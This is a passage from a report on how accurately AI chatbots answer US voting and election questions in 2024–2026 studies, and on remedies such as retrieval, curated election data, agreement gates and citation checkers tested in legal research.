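In the best-known error, Llama 2 described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message, which no state allows. All five models also gave inaccurate answers about registering in Nevada. Four stated that registration closes weeks before the election, although Nevada introduced same-day registration in 2019. The fifth, Llama 2, mentioned same-day registration but wrongly added that voters need proof of residency, when a driver's license is enough. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, who took part in the test, said that anyone who had asked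 close to Election Day would never have voted.

The models also had trouble with polling places. Seven panels each asked where to vote in a zip code they knew, and Gemini got six of the seven wrong. When asked about a zip code in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, it replied that no voting precinct had that code. GPT-4 declined to list addresses and linked to official websites instead, which is the right response when a zip code alone isn't enough to identify a polling place.

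GPT-4 had the lowest share of inaccurate answers overall, about 20 percent. Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral all exceeded 60 percent. Each model was asked only 26 questions, so GPT-4's true rate could have been anywhere from about 9 to 38 percent.

Meta and Google objected to the use of APIs. Meta added that when its staff tried the same prompts in the Meta AI chatbot, most responses directed users to official sources. Those responses would count as abstentions, so the chatbot may have avoided Llama 2's mistakes mainly by not answering. All five models are now obsolete, and they probably had no web search, so the 51 percent figure is a poor guide to current chatbots.

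### Six models in ten states

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a June 2026 study by de la Fuente and colleagues for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Of these, 1,800 were to neutral questions that an ordinary voter might ask, and 600 were to leading questions about disputed claims, such as whether hackers can get into voting machines.

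The table shows the share of neutral questions that each model answered accurately and completely. The sign ≈ marks figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | ≈60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | ≈56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | ≈50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

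GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly ahead of the other four models in English. Each model answered 150 neutral questions per language, so the other four models' scores have a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too large to rank them reliably.

As explained earlier, the English answers yield three failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Share of answers | Approximate number out of 900 |
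|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 6% | 54 |
| Inaccurate or outdated | 12% | 108 |
| Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or hedging | 29% | 261 |

De la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12 percent as answers that could seriously mislead a voter. That is probably the best single figure, since a voter who turns up after the real deadline is too late even if the chatbot's date was once correct. But it may understate the danger, because an incomplete answer can also keep someone from voting. Some incomplete answers left out only useful details, but others didn't mention that a voter without ID can cast a provisional ballot.

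Nix (2026), in the *Time* article *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. However, that figure, 29 percent, is the average for all six models. The average for those three is about 21 percent, with individual rates ranging from 11 percent for ChatGPT's model to 36 percent for Claude's.

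Many of the outdated answers came from old election calendars. DeepSeek gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses. Muse Spark gave August 4 as the date of Arizona's primary, but earlier in the year the state had moved it to July 21. A voter who relied on this answer would have arrived two weeks late. Other answers relied on old laws. When asked what documents an absentee voter in Minnesota needs, models often answered that the voter's witness must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness.

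Models repeatedly suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, but some states restrict this, and breaking the rules can be a crime.

The results also varied by state. Of the answers about Georgia, 7 percent were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28 percent for Ohio. The best model answered 83 percent of the Ohio questions accurately and completely, and the worst answered 30 percent. The range for North Carolina was similar, from 27 to 87 percent. For Arizona, the models' scores were within 23 points of one another and none exceeded 70 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information about Arizona is hard for any model to find, and that the gaps for Ohio and North Carolina reflect differences in the models' abilities. This is plausible, but each model's score for a state seems to be based on only 30 answers, 15 in each language.

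Citing a larger share of official sources did not make a model more accurate. Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 gave about three citations per answer, 95 percent of them to government sites, while Gemini gave about nine, only 38 percent of them to government sites.

### Arizona's signature deadline

Arizona officials compare the signature on a mail ballot with the one in the voter's file. If the two don't match, the voter can confirm after the election that the signature is genuine, which is called curing the ballot. A temporary law allows five calendar days for this in 2026, instead of the five business days under the older rule.

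Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday, November 3. The old deadline, five business days later, would have been Tuesday, November 10. The new deadline, five calendar days later, was Sunday, November 8. A voter who heard about the problem on Thursday and planned to deal with it on Monday would have met the old deadline but missed the new one by a day.

When de la Fuente and colleagues asked how long a voter has to fix a mismatched signature, 7 of the 12 responses were outdated or inaccurate. Gemini was the only model that did not give the old deadline.

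A grader can easily miss this error because both rules contain the number five and the old one appears in genuine legal sources. The question can also mislead a model that searches, because a page that describes the old rule may not mention the temporary law that overrides it. A tester can make the error easier to see by asking for the last date the voter can act and putting November 8 in the answer key instead of "five days".

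### Utah's four digits

Utah will still count a mail ballot in 2026 without the four ID digits if the signature matches, but models seldom explained this unless asked about the digits. Their 36 answers to more general questions about voting by mail fall into three groups.

| What the answer mentioned | Answers |
|---|---|
| Neither the digits nor the signature check as a backup for them | 27 |
| The digits, but not the backup | 5 |
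| Both | 4 |

A voter who reads one of the 27 answers may leave the space blank. In 2026 this does little harm, because the signature check is normally enough for the ballot to count. The five answers that mention only the digits are a bigger problem for someone who has already mailed a ballot without the digits and now thinks it won't count.

If Utah ever dropped the backup, people would lose their votes by relying on the 27 answers, while the five would contain the information voters needed. How much an omission matters therefore depends on the law at the time, so a grader can't judge completeness from the response alone.

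### Answers in Spanish

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. Across the models, 12 percent of English answers and 18 percent of Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate, but incomplete answers accounted for nearly two thirds of the drop in quality. The Spanish answers left out more of the deadlines, exceptions and accepted documents, even though they were about as long as the English ones or longer. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", 77 percent of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 42 percent in Spanish.

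De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translation made some answers confusing, for example by mixing up polling places and county election offices. They also conclude that the models had learned the missing information but left it out of their answers, so general improvements in models are unlikely to close the gap.

Another possible cause is that models search the web less often when the question is in Spanish. Fewer than one in ten of the Spanish answers without citations were complete. Models answered about 3 percent of the leading questions without citations in English and one in six in Spanish, but the study doesn't give these shares for the neutral questions. If they were similar, answers without citations would account for roughly half of the 16-point gap. A tester could check this by forcing a search for every question in both languages.

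The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared for leading questions, where models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of English responses and 89 percent of Spanish ones. National news organizations have fact-checked many of these claims, whereas an answer about voter ID in Minnesota depends on local details.

### Why other studies report 0, 14 or 22 percent

Two other organizations published large tests in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that hired the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven AI products. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a test by *The Washington Post*. The results of both tests look inconsistent with those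 of States United, which found no errors in early 2026.

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Basic questions about three states | Any claim that official sources contradict | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Basic questions and recently changed rules in ten states | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Gardner, October sample | Common Google searches about voting | Inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
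| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides for specific addresses | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named a district |

The two middle rates measure nearly the same thing and are close to each other. Much of the remaining difference comes from the questions. States United mostly asked for facts on the front page of an election office's website, such as the date of the general election, while the *Post* set a task that requires a detailed map.

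### No errors in 402 responses

In its first round of tests, in September and October 2025, States United collected 497 responses about registration and election dates in six states. Google's AI search made errors in 6.9 percent of its responses and ChatGPT in 8.2 percent. States United found no errors in the 402 responses from its second round.

By the rule of three, a perfect score on 402 independent responses is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75 percent. But at least 79 of those responses were lists of links with no explanatory text, which couldn't state a wrong date. Excluding them raises the limit to about 0.9 percent.

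Repetition matters much more, because the published list contains only about 30 different questions, even counting each state's version separately. If a model got each question either always right or always wrong, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 10 percent, which is higher than the error rates in the first round. The true limit must be between 0.9 and 10 percent. The second round also left out three of the six original states and added new questions. ChatGPT and Google's AI search probably improved between the rounds, but these figures can't show by how much.

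The zero also doesn't measure completeness. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9 percent of its answers about governors' races, as noted earlier, and it did the same in 35.7 percent of those about attorneys general and 28.6 percent of those about secretaries of state. It did worst in Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and filing was still open. Every written answer about that race left someone out, compared with 44.4 percent of the answers about Pennsylvania's.

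This problem seems easier to fix than States United suggests, because a chatbot with web search can read a state's list of candidates when a voter asks. States United calls it a structural limitation that AI can't easily fix, since models retrieve information only periodically. The chatbots in the study hardly ever linked to state lists and relied heavily on Wikipedia instead. ChatGPT's answers about governor's races averaged more than five Wikipedia links. Choosing better pages might solve much of the problem. The list of candidates also stops changing once the ballot is final, so a test in October would probably find fewer missing names than one in January.

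### Google's switch to links

Partway through the second round, Google's AI search switched from summaries to lists of links, with only nine words of text in each response. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but none of the new responses recommended the state's election website, which 55.6 percent of the earlier summaries had mentioned.

Written summaries came back on several days in February and then disappeared again, which suggests Google was still adjusting the system. Google continued to show summaries in spot checks on other subjects.

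States United attributes the switch partly to commercial pressure, but its evidence is weak. Its researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the answer listed accuracy, fewer hallucinations, publishers' concerns and advertising revenue. A model can produce a plausible list of motives without any information about the company's decision. A wish to avoid election errors would explain the change equally well.

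For voters, the switch removed correct summaries as well as false ones. A voter who wanted only the date of the primary now had to choose from nine or ten links. Someone looking for a polling place lost less, because a summary could only have directed them to the state's lookup tool.

The switch did not apply to AI Mode, Google's separate chat interface for search. By October, AI Mode was writing voter guides for the *Post*'s test, and some of them were wrong.

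### One product wrong a third of the time

Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are closer to what people type than questions written by experts are. The project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October, but most of the answers did not concern voting rules. The 13.9 percent figure comes from a smaller October sample. Gardner does not give the sample's size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

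Fewer than half of the faulty answers were likely to do harm. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent of all the voting answers could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues' figure of 6 percent is almost the same, but it is the share of answers that were inaccurate, whether harmful or not, and it excludes outdated ones.

Error rates also varied widely around the 13.9 percent average. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered equally often, the other four would have averaged about 7 percent. For a voter who knows which chatbot they are using, that product's error rate is therefore more useful than the average.

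Claude's rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the answers came from its app or its API. Anthropic told the *Post* that a new partnership brings official voting information into conversations on Claude.ai. A test through the API could miss that information, and would have missed the pop-ups that Anthropic announced in 2024 for its chatbot only. De la Fuente and colleagues tested Claude through the API and found that 36 percent of its English answers were inaccurate, outdated or incomplete, but that count is broader than Gardner's.

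In this study, the products declined, returned an error or gave no answer to 32 percent of the Spanish voting questions and 14 percent of the same questions in English. De la Fuente and colleagues' four categories of answer add up to about 100 percent in both languages, so their six models must have refused very rarely. The most likely explanation is that companies restrict answers to election questions more in their consumer products, including Google's search summaries, than in their APIs, perhaps increasingly as an election approaches.

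### Voter guides for every county

For the *Post*, Schaul and Duncan asked chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every U.S. county and analyzed more than 3,000 guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot in November 2026, so a complete guide should have named the voter's congressional district. But 48 percent of the guides named no district, and 22 percent of the rest named the wrong one.

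Out of every 100 guides, 48 gave no district, about 11 gave the wrong one and about 41 gave the right one. The error rate is 11 percent of all guides, or 22 percent of those that named a district. In the summary of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) gives neither figure and states that chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48 percent of the time. That figure counts missing districts as wrong ones.

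The choice of denominator also affects the ranking of the chatbots. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but mainly because they usually named no district, so their low error rates don't show that they were better at matching addresses to districts.

If an assistant gets a voter's district wrong, it also names the wrong candidates. For an address in Maryland's 4th District, AI Mode named the 5th and said Representative Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. ChatGPT and Alexa also listed Senate elections that were not being held that year, ChatGPT in Missouri and Alexa for Chuck Schumer's seat in New York. Claude told a Wyoming voter "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed two Senate candidates who were actually running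 for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

Jevin West, who co-founded a misinformation research center at the University of Washington, told the *Post* that chatbots should be able to handle voting information because it doesn't change very quickly. This is fair for Senate terms, which follow a fixed six-year cycle, but less so for House districts, which several states, including Texas and California, redrew in 2025. A chatbot using an old map will put some addresses in the wrong district, much as an old statute led to the wrong deadline for Arizona voters.

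Other errors came from websites that seem to have used AI to write voter guides. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing myvotega.com, where much of the content is labeled as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and corrected the page. When an AI-written page is wrong, web search can carry the mistake into another model's answers. Testers should record the cited page as well as the wrong answer, because the same page may cause errors in several chatbots.

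Most of the guides included a warning or a link to an official lookup tool, often below hundreds of words of confidently stated detail. West doubted that such disclaimers help much, because people tend not to check an answer once they have it. He thought the separate links to a trusted voting site that ChatGPT and Claude add below many election answers were an improvement.

The guides no longer reflect how every one of these products responds. Amazon told the *Post* that it had found the cause of the errors, and it paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI also seems to have changed how ChatGPT responds to such requests after the reporters contacted it. A second test might find fewer errors, but it would not show whether the chatbots had improved on election questions in general or only on the request the *Post* reported.

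### News, bias and false claims

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which had experts judge how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. These figures have little to do with questions about how to vote.

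More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because of bias or poor sources. An answer that leans on one party's account may deserve criticism, but it isn't wrong in the way a false deadline is. The newsletter Anchor Change, written by one of Forum AI's experts, blurs this difference by warning that people who use chatbots to check facts get wrong results "nearly every time". The factual error rate of 36 percent is still high, at three times the 12 percent that de la Fuente and colleagues found for voting rules. The difference is probably because answers about current politics are longer, contain more claims and concern events that are still unfolding.

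These results matter to voters. In a poll that Anchor Change cites, people who had used AI for political information, or might, most often wanted it to summarize news or political topics (44 percent) or check claims (43 percent). But only 9 percent of the voters polled had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision.

Other studies test whether chatbots repeat false stories. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an August 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35 percent of NewsGuard's news prompts, up from 18 percent a year earlier, but those models are now more than a year old. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters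 of the time in an August 2026 test.

Models did even better on the leading questions about US elections. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models supported the false or misleading claim in only 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. The researchers cite similar findings from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They also caution that the claims were well known; a new rumor about one county would have no fact-checks for a model to find.

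A model is sometimes right not to reject a claim. Five of the six models did not refute a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. One of the two prompts on this subject begins by correctly stating that illegal ballot harvesting took place in the state's 9th District in 2018, which led officials to order a new election. A model should reject the suggestion that this makes mail voting unsafe everywhere, but it should not deny the event.

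### What voters know afterward

A chatbot that makes mistakes may still leave voters better informed than they would be without it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it matters what voters would do without a chatbot, since few people will spend hours at the county clerk's office. He would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but he thought the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

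The UK government's AI Security Institute summarizes its research in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* In a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had looked for information relevant to their vote.

The institute then ran randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They researched two of the subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. The result held for all four subjects, and it held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

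These trials are a better way to judge whether chatbots misinform people than counting wrong answers, because they measure what people believe and compare the chatbot with a tool people would otherwise use. As a check, they also measured beliefs about subjects that participants did not research, and those beliefs changed less. The trials are good evidence that chatbots do not leave the public less informed about political issues than search engines do, but they covered only short sessions with a few older models in one country.

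The finding may not carry over to deadlines and polling places, because someone who asks when the signature deadline is gets one date and acts on it. Several paragraphs about immigration contain many claims, most of them true, so one false claim does limited damage.

Researchers could settle the question with a similar trial, randomly assigning voters to use a chatbot, a search engine or their state's election website to find their registration deadline, their congressional district and the ID they need. They would grade what each voter wrote down. The official website belongs in the comparison because people can misread a correct page or give up before they find it.

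## What reduces the errors

Most remedies either give the model better source material or catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them. Several have reduced errors in tests, but they usually leave more questions unanswered or create more work for the people who check the answers.

### Retrieval in commercial legal tools

Retrieval nearly tripled accuracy on the answerable *Minecraft* questions, but a game's wiki is easier to search than a legal database. A legal database contains both overruled cases and the cases that overruled them, often in similar wording, and a rule that is correct in one state may be wrong in another.

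Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search legal material before they answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so that they could not pick questions according to the results. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had false premises. The rest were mostly research questions for lawyers, including 70 about rules that had changed or that vary by jurisdiction.

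| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

A response counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if it refused to answer or made correct statements without a citation.

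All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Practical Law, did so largely by answering fewer questions. Of the responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 21 percent from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 44 percent from Westlaw and 46 percent from Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues found that when the Thomson Reuters tools did respond, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

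The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When the researchers asked it to define the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, which is unrelated. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misinterpreted them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of its hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20 percent. One answer presented a defendant's announcement as the court's own position. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool needed a model that interpreted documents more accurately. It appears to have run on GPT-4, so a newer model might remove many of its reasoning errors.

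A citation to a real case does not show that the answer is right. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI gave a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it described a California ruling on car searches as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overturned the ruling. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product removes citations to cases marked as bad law but keeps the sentence, which would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

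### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the objection that this compared unlike products, since Practical Law searches only how-to guides, checklists and similar material. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the other product. The company then granted access, and that product, which it had called the right one for the job, hallucinated almost twice as often as Practical Law.

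Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, in which lawyers graded answers to hundreds of real research questions, showed accuracy of about 90 percent. It suggested that the study included types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. That may well explain part of the gap, since Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and do not present their rates as an estimate of what the average lawyer gets. But the company's reply does not include the questions or the grades, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

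LexisNexis objected to the broad definition of hallucination and pointed out that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the test. The researchers accept that their results do not apply to the upgraded version. The range of 17 to 33 percent is good evidence that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations in 2024, despite some advertising claims that it had, but it is weak evidence about the same products now.

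### Eight retrieval systems in 2026

Researchers can't see most parts of a commercial tool. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems whose parts they knew. Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four models. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and semantic search ranks them by similarity of meaning. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

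| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, semantic | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

On both sets of questions, GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 did better with semantic search. A search method that suits one model may hurt another, so developers have to test the whole system.

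Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported. If these errors were independent, about 24 percent of its answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one. The measured figure was 20 percent. Asking for shorter answers would probably lower that rate, but it could also lead the model to leave out more exceptions.

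An unsupported claim can still be true. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts and so is closer to this report's definition of a wrong answer. But the strict rate is sometimes higher than the ordinary one. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6 percent and the ordinary rate is 8.3 percent. That is impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so the two rates probably rest on different comparisons, and it would be unwise to rely on the strict one. The study also did not test models without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval helped.

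Only 33 of the questions asked for a specific legal fact. GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in one of those answers, while Llama with the same search did so in 22. On 13 false-premise questions, such as one that wrongly assumed the GDPR makes companies file their assessments in a public registry, GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims.

That last result did not hold when a legal expert wrote another 142 questions, including many more with false premises. The same system made unsupported claims in about three in ten of its answers to the new questions, and its overall rate on the civil code rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent. GPT-4 with semantic search became the most reliable system, at 4.2 percent on the GDPR and 8.5 percent on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize. The weakest model did stay near the bottom, but someone choosing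 a system from the first set of questions would not have picked the most reliable one.

In Das and colleagues' figures, the systems made unsupported claims less often on citizens' questions than on legal experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons, although the paper describes questions from non-experts as particularly challenging. Three of the four exceptions involved keyword search and an older model on the French code. The citizens' questions are the closest in the study to simple factual questions, because most asked for plain facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim on only one of 55. With so few questions, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent. The questions were also tidier than the ones Lou and Shin expect from people without lawyers.

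### Curated election data

A chatbot can draw on data that somebody maintains for the purpose instead of searching the open web. Democracy Works, a US nonprofit, compiles voting information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. Democracy Works (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI on May 27. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the data were live in ChatGPT nationwide by October 20, two weeks before the midterms, and the responses also link to official sources.

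Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenAI and Democracy Works partnership* lists all federal, state, county, municipal and school board elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, along with voting locations, ballot information and ID requirements.

Claude's arrangement looks more limited. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a banner on Claude.ai that sends people who ask about registration, polling places or dates to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. The banner doesn't correct errors in Claude's own answer. In October, Anthropic described a newer partnership to *The Washington Post*, which may have given Claude something closer to ChatGPT's feed.

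No test described here isolated the effect of either arrangement. De la Fuente and colleagues ran their study in June, before ChatGPT had the data, and accessed OpenAI's model through the API. The October tests did not compare answers with and without the data, and OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures.

The feed should help most with polling places and with dates left over from 2024, two of the most common problems in the voting studies. It may help less with omissions, because the model can still leave relevant data out of its answer. It is also unclear whether the feed includes details like Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature. A tester could use the population threshold to find out how much the feed helps, by asking ChatGPT and a chatbot without the feed about local elections in towns just above and just below 5,000 people. If ChatGPT's advantage is larger in the bigger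 towns, the feed is probably responsible.

Web search can help only if the chatbot uses it. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) describes a test of whether the model searches, using more than 200 prompts about the midterms, each in three versions. The test does not show whether the page the model finds is current.

Medicine could use the same approach, since regulators already maintain official drug labels. A chatbot could take maximum doses directly from the current label instead of relying on its training data.

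### Making a system abstain

Better sources do not help when the right document is missing. In those cases, the text-generating models in Demir's court-opinion test picked a wrong description of the cited case 38 to 86 percent of the time. Demir also tested four decision models, a new type built on language models that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026.

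Jev was the most cautious of the ten models. It picked a wrong description in 30.1 percent of the items with no right answer. It also answered "none" for 26.2 percent of the items that had one, compared with 4.2 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best text-generating model.

This caution reduced errors very little. The published rates imply that Jev chose a wrong description in about 18 percent of all 5,314 items and Gemini in about 19 percent. Jev guessed less often than Gemini when the right answer was missing from the list, but chose a wrong answer more often when the right one was there. A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model abstains on the right questions.

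Combining two models worked better. The system accepts Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, picks the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Demir calls this an agreement gate. The results below come from 3,720 of the items.

| Outcome | Gemini alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Sent for review although the right answer was listed | 3.0% | 12.7% |

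The gate halved wrong citations and added only about 1 percent to the cost of running the models. It takes more human time than the table indicates, because the table counts items with no right answer as "correct" if the system declined them or sent them for review. About 31 percent of all items had no right answer. Between 35 and 44 percent of items would therefore come back without a citation, compared with less than a quarter for Gemini alone.

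The gate removes 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items and adds 9.7 needless reviews, so under the penalty rule it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. For a court filing, the ratio is surely much higher. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2 percent or less.

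Those figures depend on how often the right authority is missing, and nobody knows how often that happens in real legal research. If the right authority is rarely missing, more of the reviews will be unnecessary.

The same idea would work for a registration deadline. The system could get the date from two models and withhold the answer if they differ. This would fail if both models relied on the same outdated page, and it would have done little to catch the errors that all six models in the voting study made because of Pennsylvania's old rule on undated ballots.

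### Checking citations afterward

Software can also check a finished document. To test a checker, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeals briefs that predate ChatGPT and put errors into half of them, such as a nonexistent case, a wrong page number or a changed word in a quotation. They added the 300 model-written holdings that they had compared with the opinions in Westlaw. The checker lists possible errors in each excerpt.

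Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A checker that flags everything has a low F1 because its precision is poor, even though its recall is perfect. F1 is also low for a checker that flags only the most blatant fake, which may have perfect precision but finds almost nothing.

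| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

In a stack of filings with 100 errors, GPT-5 with tools would catch 84 and raise about 123 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. Claude Code has the better F1 score, but a clerk who wants to catch as many fake cases as possible might still prefer GPT-5 and accept the extra work of checking its false alarms.

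In practice, a larger share of the flags would be false, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error, far more than in most real filings. If only 2 percent of citations were faulty and the checkers raised false alarms at the same rate per correct citation, about one in 24 of GPT-5's flags would be right, and about one in six of Claude Code's. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a clerk should treat a flag as a reason to look up the citation, not as evidence of fabrication.

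Many false alarms, in which a model flags a correct citation as hallucinated, come from gaps in free databases. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed 40 of the others in other sources. A clerk with access to Westlaw can quickly check most of these citations.

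The lack of a flag is stronger evidence against some kinds of error than others. GPT-5 with tools found 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers, largely because many free copies of opinions lack the official pagination. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations, and it ran out of its 30 steps in 29.5 percent of excerpts. Newer models are probably more efficient, but a full check of the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would still take thousands of searches.

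Checking a claim is easier when the model has the right document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court and short claims about each one. The models judged whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Their accuracy ranged from 81 to 97 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but the researchers had also used it to help build the test, which may have given it an advantage.

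Most of the remaining errors came from accepting claims that the decision did not address. On average, the models accepted 15.4 percent of these claims, compared with 4.3 percent of the claims that a decision contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described an offense as leaving the scene of an accident, while the decision gave only the statute number, and many lawyers would call that claim accurate. Still, a checker that fills gaps from memory is unlikely to catch the errors of a model that does the same.

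Only 8 of the 3,396 claims defeated all seven models. That supports using several different checkers, much as the agreement gate does.

### Links and disclaimers

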